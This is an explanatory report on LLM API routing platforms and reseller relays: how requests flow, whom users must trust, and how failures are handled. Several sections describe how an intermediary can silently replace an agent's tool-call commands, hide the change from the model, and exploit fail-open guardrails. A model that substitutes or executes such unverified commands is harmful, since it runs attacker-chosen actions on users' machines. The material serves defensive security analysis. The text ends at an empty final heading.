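# Routing platforms for LLM APIs: how an intermediary can alter requests and responses

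## What is an LLM routing platform, and why do people use one?

An LLM routing platform is a service or program that receives calls to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and forwards each call to one of several companies that run them. OpenRouter is a large public example. The user asks for a particular model, and OpenRouter sends the request to a company that hosts it. Rašić (2026) calls OpenRouter a middleman in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*.

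An LLM routing platform is a service that passes messages between a client and multiple providers. The client is the user's application or agent, which sends requests and acts on the responses. A provider is a company that runs a model and answers the requests. It may be the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a hosting firm that runs models developed elsewhere. A client can also call a provider directly through the provider's API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. But each provider has its own address, account and bill, and often its own format. A routing platform gives the client one address and one account for all of them. To do so, it has to read every message it forwards, which means its operator can also change them.

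### One request, from client to provider and back

Connecting a client to a routing platform usually means setting the address to which the client sends its requests and an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. Anyone who copies the key can spend the owner's money. The Python example in OpenRouter's developer guide *Tool & Function Calling* uses OpenAI's own software library and changes only the address and the key.

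The request is a block of structured text. Here is a short invented one from a coding assistant, in the format that OpenRouter's *API Reference* sets out:

```json
{
  "model": "openai/gpt-5.2",
  "messages": [
    {"role": "system", "content": "You are a coding assistant."},
    {"role": "user", "content": "Do the tests pass?"}
  ],
  "tools": [{
    "type": "function",
    "function": {
      "name": "run_command",
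      "description": "Run a shell command in the project folder",
      "parameters": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {"command": {"type": "string"}},
        "required": ["command"]
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The message list holds the conversation so far. Its first entry is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the application's developer writes and the user often never sees. The tool list describes functions that the client can run. In this example there is only one, which executes a command on the user's computer. The API key is sent outside this block, in a line called the authorization header.

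All of it crosses the internet under TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption used for ordinary web pages. The server first proves its identity with a certificate. The two sides then agree on secret keys and encrypt everything they exchange, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read the traffic or change it unnoticed. TLS protects a single connection between two parties, called a hop. A routed request makes two hops, because the client's encrypted connection ends at the platform, which opens another to the provider.

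*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a routing platform handles requests between the client and the provider. The platform checks the key it issued to the client. It then picks a provider account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. When the answer arrives, the platform relays it to the client and records how many tokens the exchange used.

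Models read and write text in tokens, each typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most providers charge per million tokens, with different prices for input and output. A model generates its answer one token at a time. If the client requests streaming, the platform passes on the pieces of the answer as they arrive, and at OpenRouter the last piece includes the token count. OpenRouter calculates the price from the total the provider reports and deducts it from the user's prepaid credit.

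### Tool calls, agents and auto-approval mode

The answer to the request above might look like this, without streaming and with invented figures:

```json
{
  "id": "gen-4f2a",
  "model": "openai/gpt-5.2",
  "choices": [{
    "finish_reason": "tool_calls",
    "message": {
      "role": "assistant",
      "content": null,
      "tool_calls": [{
        "id": "call_abc123",
        "type": "function",
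        "function": {
          "name": "run_command",
          "arguments": "{\"command\": \"npm test\"}"
        }
      }]
    }
  }],
  "usage": {"prompt_tokens": 148, "completion_tokens": 19,
            "total_tokens": 167, "cost": 0.0005}
}
```

The response contains a tool call and no text for the user. A tool call is the structured part of a response that specifies something for the client to run, in this case the command that starts a JavaScript project's tests. According to OpenAI, the application offers the tools, receives a tool call, runs the code itself and sends the output back in a second request. The model then returns either a final answer or more tool calls.

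An agent is a program that repeats this cycle until the task is done. Coding agents search a project's files, edit them, run commands and adjust their plan to the results. The model keeps no memory between calls in this format, so each new request repeats the earlier instructions, files and results, which makes the requests long. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), the average request from an agent in October 2026 contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. The median gap between an agent's requests was 8.5 seconds.

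Many coding agents can ask the user for permission before each tool call, but in auto-approval mode they run the call without asking. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) write that most users run coding agents in this mode, though they base this on earlier studies rather than their own count. As Xie and colleagues point out, a coding agent's tool calls run on the developer's machine with the developer's own authority. In auto-approval mode, the machine therefore executes whatever command the response contains.

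### Three kinds of platform

Routing platforms can run much the same software but differ in who operates it, who holds the keys to the provider accounts, and who receives the money.

A hosted aggregator is a routing platform that a company runs for public use. OpenRouter is one, and Hugging Face, best known as a site for sharing AI models, runs another. The user pays the aggregator, which pays the provider. As of November 2026, OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee (at least $0.80) on each credit purchase and added no markup to the providers' token prices. Hugging Face charges the providers' rates and adds no fee.

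A self-hosted gateway is routing software, such as LiteLLM or New API, that an organisation runs itself. The organisation opens its own accounts with providers, pays them directly and can give its staff internal keys.

A reseller relay sells access to models, often at a discount or in places where the provider does not offer them. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such a service a shadow API if it gives indirect access to proprietary models, bypasses the provider's regional restrictions, sells under its own credentials and does not document its route to the provider. OpenRouter does not count because it discloses its routing. They found 17 shadow APIs, 15 of them run by individuals who disclosed no clear identity. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing. Reselling breaks the provider's terms of service, and OpenAI warns that customers may lose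 their accounts for accessing or reselling its services from unsupported countries.

| | Hosted aggregator | Self-hosted gateway | Reseller relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A company, as a public service | The user's own organisation | A third party, often an unnamed individual |
| Who holds the provider keys | The company, unless the user supplies a key | The organisation | The reseller |
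| Who pays whom | User pays company, company pays provider | Organisation pays provider | User pays reseller; the rest of the route is undocumented |

Different categories in the table can run the same software. Of the 17 relays, Zhang and colleagues traced 11 to open-source gateway programs, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. A company can install one of these programs to manage its own keys, and a reseller can use the same program to sell API access. A client cannot tell the two apart from the format of the responses.

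In the common form of bring your own key (BYOK), the user gives an application or agent their own API key and, often, the address of a routing platform. Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key*, a manual page for a desktop assistant, describes a typical case in which the user enters a key from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or OpenRouter and pays that company at its standard rates. The traffic goes through a routing platform if the user enters an OpenRouter key, but the same application doesn't need one if they enter an Anthropic key.

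Hosted aggregators use the same term for a different arrangement, in which the user stores a provider's key with the platform. The platform encrypts the key and attaches it to the user's requests. The provider then bills the user, but the requests still pass through the platform. In November 2026 OpenRouter did this without a fee for the first $25,000 of usage a month on its pay-as-you-go plan, and charged 5% of the normal price beyond that. If the user's key fails, OpenRouter by default uses its own accounts and deducts the cost from the user's credit.

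### Choosing a provider and choosing a model

"Routing" can mean choosing a model or choosing a provider to run it, and the two are easily confused. A client might request a particular open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters so that any company can host it. A dozen providers may offer that model at different prices. The platform has to choose a provider, and perhaps one of several accounts with that provider, but the model stays the same.

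OpenRouter documents its default rule, as of October 2026. It gives priority to providers without a significant outage in the last 30 seconds. Among the cheapest of these it picks at random, with weights that fall with the square of the price: if provider *i* charges *p<sub>i</sub>*, its chance of coming first is

P(*i*) = (1/*p<sub>i</sub>*²) / Σ<sub>j</sub> (1/*p<sub>j</sub>*²).

If three stable providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, their chances of being tried first are about 73%, 18% and 8%. If the $2 provider has just had outages, it moves to the end of the queue, and the $1 provider is tried first 90% of the time. Users can override this rule by fixing the order of providers, excluding some, capping the price, requiring providers that do not store prompts, or forbidding retries with another provider.

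In model routing, the client sends a general name such as "openrouter/auto", and the platform rates the request and chooses a model to suit it. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* describes the same idea for a self-hosted gateway, which can send simple questions to a cheap model and harder tasks to a stronger one, choosing from a list the organisation has drawn up. OpenRouter says model routing "sits on top of provider routing", meaning that the platform picks the model first and then a host for it.

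When a client names one model, the platform may choose only which host runs it. A client can also agree in advance to a change of model by sending "auto" or a list of acceptable models to try in order. In both cases, the response includes a field naming the model that answered, and the client receives this field through the platform.

### Reasons for use, and scale

People use routing platforms mainly for convenience. A developer can try a new model by changing one line of code, without a new contract, API key or library. Fu and colleagues also list cheaper access, fallback when something fails, and not having to handle the differences between providers.

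Users save money when several hosts compete to serve the same model, or when a router sends easy work to a cheaper model. If a model has only one host, an aggregator that passes on list prices and charges 5.5% for credit makes it slightly more expensive. People use reseller relays mainly because they sell access at a discount.

Failover means sending a request to another provider or model when the first choice fails. It is most useful to businesses whose products depend on getting an answer. If a provider returns a server error or refuses requests because the account has reached its limit, OpenRouter tries another provider, and the user may not notice.

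Regional restrictions account for much of the demand for relays. Zhang and colleagues note that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, and most of the researchers they found using relays worked at institutions in restricted regions. Organisations also use routing platforms to see all their usage in one place. OpenRouter breaks usage down by model, provider and key. By default it logs times, models and token counts but not prompts or answers, and it gives a 1% discount to users who let it log those too.

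When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe in August, it reported that more than 10 million developers and companies used its platform, which processed over 10 trillion tokens a day. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) dates the acquisition to November. By OpenRouter's count, the platform processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, or about 36 trillion a day, up from 5.4 trillion in the week of December 1, 2025. Over the twelve months to November 2026, it handled 209 billion requests, and the number of providers behind it rose from 78 to 131.

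Most of that volume now comes from agents. API keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic accounted for 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, but only 21% of requests. OpenRouter classifies keys by their behavior, such as how often they call tools and how quickly their requests follow one another, so a person may still be watching closely behind an "agentic" key.

There is no central count of self-hosted gateways. As of July 2026, Fu and colleagues put LiteLLM at roughly 40,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 240 million downloads from Docker Hub, a library of packaged software. They put New API at 25,400 stars and 1.25 million downloads. Automated systems download such packages repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how many organisations use them. The best evidence on the use of reseller relays comes from academic research. Among papers with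 published code from two leading 2024 conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that called LLM APIs, 21 of which used at least one relay. A wider search had found 187 papers that used relays by December 6, 2025.

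## How does a routing platform change whom the user must trust?

A developer who calls OpenAI directly has to trust OpenAI to run the right model, return its answer unchanged and handle the prompts as promised. With a routing platform, the developer still has to trust OpenAI and must also trust the platform's operator, who can read the same prompts and delivers the answer. Fu and colleagues call this layer a new trust boundary.

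### Two encrypted hops

On a direct connection, the client knows from the certificate which company it is connected to. TLS also attaches to each piece of the response a check value computed with keys that only the client and the provider hold, so the check fails if the data changes in transit. When a tool call arrives intact from OpenAI's server, the client can reasonably infer that OpenAI's model produced it.

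On a routed connection, the client can verify that it is talking to the platform and that it received the bytes the platform sent. The provider's certificate goes to the platform and never reaches the client. Between the two hops, the platform holds the conversation unencrypted in memory. Xie and colleagues write that the agent cannot tell from outside whether it received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

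Stricter versions of TLS do not show whether a routing platform passed on the provider's tool call faithfully. In mutual TLS, the client also proves its identity with a certificate, and in certificate pinning, the client accepts only a certificate it already knows. Security researchers quoted in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) point out that both methods authenticate the endpoint the client chose, which here is the routing platform.

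To read or alter messages, a network attacker, such as someone who controls a Wi-Fi router, must break the encryption, forge a certificate or divert the traffic to a server that passes for the real one. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, contrast this attacker with the platform, which doesn't have to do any of this because the user entered its address in the settings. They compare the platform's position to that of the adversary in Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's 1983 model, who can read, replace or drop any message on a channel. Cryptographers design protocols to withstand that adversary, but here the user gives the platform the adversary's position, along with the keys.

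### The response-path integrity gap

Luo and colleagues write a model's response as

r = (x, c),

where x is the text that a person reads and c is the execution-bearing field, the structured part that determines what the agent does next. In the coding assistant's response shown earlier, x was empty and c was the call to run_command with the argument "npm test". The agent parses c and runs it, a step they write as exec(c).

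On a direct connection, an agent can assume that the model it called produced the response, because there is no intermediary between it and the provider. On a routed connection, that assumption may be false, but the agent still executes part of the response without checking whether the model produced it. The *response-path integrity gap* is the lack of any binding between the part that the agent executes and the model that is supposed to have produced it.

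Agents do check the form of a tool call. In the example, the tool definition requires one argument, "command", which must be a string. But every shell command is a string. If the platform replaces c with some other command c′ in the same format, the agent runs c′ exactly as it would have run c. For Luo and colleagues, an attacker succeeds when

exec(c′) ≠ exec(c) and view(r′) ≈ view(r),

where r′ is the altered response and "view" covers everything the developer inspects afterwards. In other words, the agent does something different and the record still looks plausible. The gap gives the attacker the first half almost for free, while the second depends on the skill of the attack.

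Users give the platform access so that it can route their requests, which requires little more than the model name. But the usual API format puts the model name in the same block of text as the conversation, and TLS encrypts the whole block, so the platform has to decrypt everything. When the response comes back, the platform encrypts it again with the keys for its connection to the client. Those keys produce a valid check value for any text, whether the platform copied it from the provider or wrote it itself. A platform that is allowed to read the traffic can therefore also rewrite it, which Luo and colleagues call a "silent trust expansion".

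They also write that users permit reading but never authorise changes to what the agent executes. This distinction is less clear for responses as a whole. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, note that a platform may convert between API formats, reuse stored responses or switch to a fallback model that the user has accepted. A platform that offers Anthropic's models in OpenAI's format has to rewrite every response. Users therefore authorise some changes but cannot tell them from unauthorised ones. The narrower claim about what the agent executes is more defensible, since converting a tool call to another format should leave the tool's name and arguments unchanged.

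The gap exists even when the operator is honest, because it comes from the design of the connection. It is also widespread, though Luo and colleagues overstate the evidence for this. They write that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a setup that sends traffic through a relay. Their survey covered the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 to which a custom address could apply, of which 23 accepted the user's own key or a custom address. This shows that most of those 25 *can* send their traffic through a relay, and the sample was drawn from applications that already use one.

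*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Crosley reports that none checked whether a response was intact. Clients could make this check if providers signed their responses.

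The definition leaves out some cases. Some agents run code they find in the free text, so for them part of x belongs in c. A person can also copy a command from x and run it by hand. Requests have the same weakness, because the provider cannot check that a request is the one the client wrote.

### Why aligning the model does not close the gap

Developers train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This alignment training affects which tokens the model generates, but it cannot prevent a platform from swapping c for c′ after the model has finished. If the model refuses to make a tool call, the platform can still insert that call into the response.

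A routing platform can rewrite a response after the model produces it, without having to change the model's behaviour. In prompt injection, an attacker tries to change that behaviour by planting text for the model to read, which is harder to do with a better-aligned model.

A platform that alters a command in the model's response can also hide the change from the model. Each request repeats the conversation so far, so at the next turn the model could notice that the agent ran a command it never asked for, and object. But the platform can put the original command back before forwarding the request. Alignment is more useful when a platform alters the *request*, because the model still has to process the altered version and may refuse it.

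### Chains of relays

A routed request can pass through more than one intermediary. Crosley describes an example from Liu and colleagues' study, in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site:

developer → Taobao reseller → second-tier aggregator → OpenRouter → model host

A request that goes from the developer through a reseller, an aggregator and OpenRouter to the model host makes four hops, each encrypted separately. All three intermediaries hold the full conversation in plaintext. The developer configures only the first hop. The reseller knows the developer's account and its own supplier. OpenRouter has the aggregator as its customer and no direct dealings with the developer. The model host receives the request from OpenRouter.

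Suppose the aggregator replaces "npm test" with another command. OpenRouter has already sent the correct answer and does not see what happens to it afterwards. The reseller receives a well-formed tool call from the aggregator, its usual supplier, over a valid TLS connection, and forwards it. A developer who later discovers the damage would naturally suspect the reseller, which did nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues note the same problem in their own tests of relays, where a response may reveal a problem without showing which intermediary caused it.

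Each extra intermediary adds risk. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of leaving the traffic unaltered, the chance that all three did would be 0.95³, or about 86%. The 95% is invented, and a buyer has no good way to estimate the actual probability for companies they have never heard of.

Hidden hops also occur in practice. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays as decoys, and other people's relay services began sending traffic through them. The decoys received traffic from 440 Codex sessions. The users could not have seen from their own settings that their traffic passed through a research team's machines. The experiment does not show how common such chains are.

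### What each party can do

The table compares what each party on or near the path could do from its position, not what it actually does. The baseline is a network attacker.

| Party | Can read | Can change | Can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacker who has not broken TLS | Addresses, sizes and timing | Nothing without the client noticing | The whole connection |
| Platform operator | The full conversation, including any passwords or keys in it | Prompts, settings, choice of model, answers, tool calls, and the reported model name and token count | Any request or answer |
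| Intruder with full control of the platform | The same, plus the provider keys stored there | The same | The same |
| Later relay in a chain | The conversation as it arrives, but normally not the client's key for the first platform | The same, though an earlier relay can alter the answer again on its way back | Anything that passes through it |
| Company hosting the model | The request as it arrives | The model, its settings and the answer before it leaves | The answer, or all service to the account |

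Some of these powers are easier for the client to notice than others. Reading leaves no trace, and Wu and colleagues observe that a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers. Withholding usually shows up as an error or a missing answer, but the client can't easily tell whether the platform or the provider caused it. Changes are easier to notice than reading but harder to notice than withholding. Wu and colleagues assume that an operator may treat accounts or prompts differently, or behave well when it recognises a test.

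When the operator is trustworthy, the main remaining risk is an intruder. An organisation that runs its own gateway doesn't have to trust an outside operator, but it has added a program that holds its provider keys and can read all its traffic. Anyone who breaks into that program gains the operator's powers.

A user who calls a model directly must also trust the company that hosts it. Xie and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume in their analyses that this provider is honest. Routing can increase the number of hosts the user must trust. When a user asks an aggregator for an open-weight model, the platform may choose a different host for each request, so the user relies on every eligible host.

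### What contracts add

A well-known aggregator and an anonymous reseller have the same technical ability to alter requests and responses. They differ in what they promise and in whether anyone can hold them to those promises.

Direct customers have promises from the provider. OpenAI has not trained its models on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, although it may keep prompts and responses in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic agrees in its commercial terms that customers own their outputs and that it may not train models on their content. Both companies make these promises to the account holder, which is the platform when it uses its own provider account.

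An aggregator's customer therefore needs promises from the aggregator too. In its *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), OpenRouter warrants that its service will work as its documentation describes. If it does not, OpenRouter must correct the fault, and if it fails to do so within 60 days, the customer can end the agreement and recover the unused part of any prepaid fees. OpenRouter does not promise that the service will be completely secure. For most claims, it limits its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses such as lost data. Prompts and answers count as confidential information, and the limit for breaches of confidentiality is $500,000.

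Under its agreement with OpenRouter, a company that spends $2,000 a year through the platform could recover at most $2,000 on an ordinary claim, even if an altered command caused more damage. The agreement also makes customers responsible for any use they make of the output.

OpenRouter accepts responsibility for its subcontractors, such as the firms that host its servers, but says that model providers are not subcontractors. Customers have to read and accept each provider's terms themselves. OpenRouter also says in its *Privacy Policy* (2025) that it does not control, and is not responsible for, how models handle inputs and outputs, including their use for training. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, found the same wording in the version dated August 31, 2026.

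By default, OpenRouter does not store prompts or responses, but it makes a few exceptions. It screens requests to detect child sexual abuse material and may keep what it flags. It samples a small number of prompts to sort them by topic, and stores the results anonymously. For some models, OpenRouter or the provider may also keep any prompt or response to prevent abuse.

Users can restrict their requests to hosts that do not store data, a policy called zero data retention. According to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*, a guide from June 2026, if OpenRouter cannot establish a clear policy for a host, it assumes that the host both keeps data and trains on it. It does not count temporary caching in memory as retention. For Anthropic's models, the setting excludes Anthropic's own service and leaves the copies hosted by Amazon and Google, so a user who turns it on to limit exposure must trust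 one of those companies instead. On its business and enterprise plans, OpenRouter also offers to process prompts and answers entirely within the EU or the US.

These promises give an identifiable company reasons to behave well and give customers something to enforce in a New York court. But a customer first has to discover a breach and show who caused it, and secret copying leaves nothing for the customer to discover. Even a visible difference may not prove a breach. Wu and colleagues note that a fallback or an added instruction may be part of the service the customer bought if the platform disclosed it. A contract with the operator also does not bind an intruder.

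A user who stores their own provider key with an aggregator is covered by the provider's promises, but the aggregator can still read and alter every message.

Someone who buys from an unauthorised reseller has much less contractual protection. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, describes a trade in access to Claude through relays called "transfer stations" and sellers on Taobao, although Anthropic does not offer its models in China. The provider makes its promises to whoever holds the account behind the relay, and the buyer may not know who that is. The reseller may also make promises, but most of the relays that Zhang and colleagues found had no clearly identified operator whom a buyer could sue. OpenRouter's enterprise contract prohibits resale, so a reseller using such an account risks losing it without notice. If Anthropic closes the account behind a relay, the buyer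 loses the service and has no contract with Anthropic to support a complaint.

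## What goes wrong when a connection or a provider fails?

Providers fail often enough that routing platforms plan for it. A server may crash or take too long to answer, an account may reach its rate limit (a cap on requests per minute), or the connection may break halfway through a response. The platform then has to decide what the client receives, and most of the options change the request or the response, so even an honest operator can cause some of the same harm as a dishonest one.

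### Retry, failover or error

The platform can retry the request with the same host, send it to another host of the same model, switch to another model, or return an error. Documentation usually calls switching models a fallback.

When a host fails, OpenRouter switches to another by default, but it switches models only if the client has listed alternatives. In LiteLLM, the gateway's operator lists the alternatives, so the person sending the request may not know what they are. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes separate lists for different kinds of failure.

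| Failure | OpenRouter | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Server error, timeout or rate limit | Another host of the same model, then the next model on the client's list | Retries if the operator has set them, then the operator's general list |
| Prompt too long for the model | Next model on the client's list | The operator's list for long prompts, or other backups if there is none |
| Refusal by a content filter | Next model on the client's list | The operator's content-policy list |
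| Stream breaks midway | An error message inside the stream | A fallback can take over if the operator has set one |

OpenRouter goes through the client's list of models once and returns the last error if every model fails. If a request is malformed, OpenRouter returns an error without trying another host, since that host would reject it too.

Other gateways switch to a fallback in more cases. Cloudflare, a network company that also offers an AI gateway, does so by default after any error from the model. ngrok's *Handle Gateway Errors* includes the case where the provider rejects the gateway's key, so an operator might not notice for some time that a key has stopped working.

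### Truncated answers and tool calls

Streaming makes failures harder to notice because a web server sends its status code before the content. Once a provider has begun to respond, OpenRouter can no longer change the status code from 200 (success), even if the model has not yet produced a token. If the provider then fails, OpenRouter reports the error in the last message of the stream, which may be the only one. A client that checks only the status code will treat the answer as complete.

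A stream can also end without a closing message. Atlassian, a software company that gives app developers access to language models, suggests detecting this by checking for a missing finish reason. A timeout may not help, because Cloudflare's only limits the wait for the first part of a response, and the gateway then waits for the rest.

A program may treat a truncated tool call as complete. Suppose a model writes the command "rm -r build/cache", which deletes a cache folder, and the connection breaks after "build". The arguments are no longer valid JSON, the structured format of tool calls, so a strict client rejects them. But some software repairs broken JSON by adding the missing quotation marks and brackets, which here would produce a valid command that deletes the whole build folder. If the stream breaks between two tool calls, the client may receive a complete command to stop a server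 but not the command to restart it.

Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent may act on an early piece of a tool call before the stream ends, so a check at the end comes too late. The router they designed forwards the end marker only after the provider has finished, and the client can reject any response without one. An ordinary platform could cut a response short and add the marker itself.

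Tool calls can also lose parts even when no connection fails. Agno's *Preserve tool names throughout LiteLLM streaming responses* (2026) describes a bug in Agno's agent software, which the company fixed in March 2026. Empty strings in LiteLLM's streamed responses overwrote tool names that the software had already received.

Resuming an interrupted answer is also difficult. Atlassian describes sending the partial text back to the model with an instruction to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically either continued or said that the earlier text had already fulfilled the instruction. If that claim is wrong, the user is told that an incomplete answer is complete.

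### Repeated actions and costs

Repeating a model call is usually harmless apart from the cost, because the call only produces text. It becomes dangerous once the agent has acted on part of the response. Suppose an agent makes a payment based on a tool call early in the response, and then the stream breaks. If the agent resends the original request, which contains no record of the payment, the model may generate the payment call again with a new identifier. The payment service can detect the duplicate only if the agent attaches the same reference number to both attempts.

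Retries also multiply when several programs make them. If a client tries a request three times, and the gateway tries each of two models four times, one request can become 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 calls to providers. During an outage at OpenAI, failed logins led clients to retry more often, which increased the load on other services.

When a client closes the connection during a streamed response, OpenRouter can stop the response if it comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not if it comes from Google, Mistral or Amazon Bedrock. With those three, the model keeps generating and the user pays for the complete response. OpenRouter's policy is not to charge for failed requests, though it acknowledges that users have reported charges for some rate-limit errors and partial outputs.

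### Changes of model and data policy

Besides the model name in the response, some platforms add headers that indicate a fallback answered. Cloudflare's header shows which step succeeded, and LiteLLM's counts the attempted fallbacks. The client has to check for these headers, which, like the model name, come from the platform. That matters more when an operator hides a substitution for profit.

In March 2026 AurInfer Labs, which runs an AI gateway, had trouble with a provider and redirected all affected requests for GPT OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, to another model. Pingoru's *AurInfer Labs incident* (2026) reproduces the status notice, which calls the replacement only "an alternative model". The company declared the incident over 16 minutes later. An agent working during that time would not normally have seen the notice, because agents do not usually read status pages.

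A fallback can also change the request. Some providers return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the client sends it back on the next turn. Another provider can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM removes it and the new model has to reason from scratch. Even a new host for the same model may silently ignore settings it doesn't support. OpenRouter has an option to exclude hosts that don't support every setting in the request.

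OpenRouter suggests moving to an unfiltered model when a filtered one refuses to reply. This is useful if the filter is oversensitive, but the client will then get a refusal only if *every* model on its list refuses, so the least strict model determines what the application will answer.

The replacement host may also be in another country or keep data for longer. LiteLLM's *Router* describes retrying failed calls in different regions. LiteLLM can restrict requests to the EU, but the operator has to turn on a check that runs before each call and, for some providers, label the region by hand. OpenRouter users can exclude hosts that train on prompts. If a request falls back from the user's own provider key to OpenRouter's account, the user's agreement with the provider no longer covers it.

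Earlier LiteLLM releases would fall back to a model even if the caller's key did not permit it. The current version skips such models unless the operator turns off the permission check.

### Filters that fail open

Many gateways pass requests or responses through a guardrail, a filter that looks for problems such as leaked passwords or dangerous tool calls. The filter is often a separate service, so it can fail while the gateway is still running. It *fails closed* if the platform then blocks the traffic, and *fails open* if the platform lets the traffic through unchecked.

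LiteLLM blocks traffic by default when a guardrail filter fails. Operators can set it to let traffic through unfiltered when the filter is unreachable, or after any error. LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* calls the second setting "a complete bypass on failure" and advises against it where the filter is a firm security boundary. LiteLLM logs every bypass at the critical level, so operators can set an alert.

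A gateway's setting for handling failures may not cover failures inside the filter. Fiddler, a company whose filter works with LiteLLM, says in its documentation that LiteLLM blocks a request by default if it can't reach Fiddler. If Fiddler answers but one of its internal checks has timed out, Fiddler lets the request through unless the operator has chosen otherwise. LiteLLM then receives a valid reply, so its own rule for failures doesn't apply. Fiddler's sample configuration blocks the request in both cases.

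According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if the content filter does not respond, Cloudflare stops the request when any category of harmful content is set to "block". If categories are set only to "flag", the request continues unchecked. The operator then loses only the warning, because a flag would not have stopped the request anyway.

A gateway that filters a streamed response has little time to check each piece. LangWatch, another gateway, gives its filter 50 milliseconds per piece. If the filter takes longer, the piece goes through, even if the operator has set the gateway to fail closed. LangWatch can also check the whole response afterwards, but by then the client already has the text.

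### Outages and availability

Failover does not help when the platform itself is down. OpenRouter lost service for about 50 minutes in August 2025 because of a database failure. It went down again in February 2026, for 38 minutes on the 17th and 35 minutes on the 19th.

OpenRouter (2026) traced the February outages to an external cache, a fast store that it used to look up API keys. The cache dropped its connections, and about 20% of requests failed. The cache was empty when it recovered, so every request needed a database lookup, and the database could not keep up. On the 17th, this caused 80–90% of requests to fail for 25 minutes. Many users saw the error "User not found", and some spent time checking valid keys. OpenRouter first blamed a simultaneous denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overload it, but the real cause became clear when the cache failed again without an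 attack.

A later outage on July 23, 2026 lasted 13 minutes, according to IsDown's *Chat (/api/v1/chat/completions) is inaccessible* (2026). Another on September 4 lasted 2 hours 44 minutes but affected only video generation and batch jobs. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History* lists seven outages from April 14, totaling 7 hours 13 minutes. If they all fell between April 14 and September 4, availability would be roughly 99.8%, counting partial failures as complete ones.

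The benefit of failover is easy to calculate if failures are independent. Let *g* be the platform's availability, *p* the availability of each provider, and *n* the number of providers that can serve the request. The request succeeds if the platform works and at least one provider works:

A = *g* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

A provider with 99% availability is down for about 88 hours a year. If a platform with 99.9% availability routes requests to two such providers, the combined availability is 0.999 × (1 − 0.01²), or about 99.89%, which means 9.6 hours of downtime a year. The platform causes nearly nine of those hours, and adding more providers can't reduce them.

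If only one host has the model, the platform lowers availability slightly, from 99% with a direct connection to 0.999 × 0.99, or about 98.9%. This applies to any model that only its developer hosts. When requests to Meta's models failed on November 25, 2026, Pingoru's *Errors on requests to Meta models* (2026) recorded that OpenRouter had identified the cause and contacted Meta.

With two providers, each available a fraction *p* of the time, routing improves availability only if the platform's own availability *g* is greater than 1/(2 − *p*). The platform must be up more than about 99.01% of the time if each provider is up 99% of the time, and more than about 99.90% if each is up 99.9% of the time. A platform no more reliable than its providers therefore improves availability by essentially nothing.

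The calculation overestimates availability when providers share a weakness. If half of each 99% provider's downtime comes from a fault that stops both, combined availability falls from 99.89% to about 99.40%. Two accounts with the same company share many such faults. On July 25, 2026, ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding agent Codex had errors for about 51 minutes and again for 34 minutes after an incompatible configuration update (OpenAI, 2026).

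Separate companies may depend on the same network. Willison, in *10 posts tagged “postmortem”*, quotes Cloudflare's account of its failure on November 18, 2025. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sent to all its machines, and the software that read the file crashed because it was over the software's size limit. A large host's failure can also disrupt other providers, because its customers move to them and may push them over their rate limits.

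### Responses delivered to the wrong user

A cancelled request can expose one user's data to another. Programs keep a pool of open connections to caches and other servers because opening a new one for every request is slow. On some of these connections, replies have no labels, so the program matches them to requests by their order. Suppose Ana cancels her request after it is sent but before the reply arrives. If the program puts the connection back in the pool without discarding that reply, Ben's request may go out on the same connection, and Ben receives Ana's data.

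On March 20, 2023, a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that OpenAI's ChatGPT used to reach its cache, matched some replies to the wrong requests. A server change had caused a surge in cancelled requests. Most mismatched replies produced an error, but some looked valid because they had the type of data the program expected. Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI also found that payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period might have been visible to others, including the last four digits of their card numbers.

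That incident happened at a provider, but routing platforms also use caches and pooled connections, and their users often cancel streamed answers. If a platform mixed up two key lookups, it could charge the wrong account. If it mixed up two model responses, Ben's agent could receive a tool call meant for Ana's computer and run it. The tool call would be well formed and would have come from the provider.

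### Causing a failure on purpose

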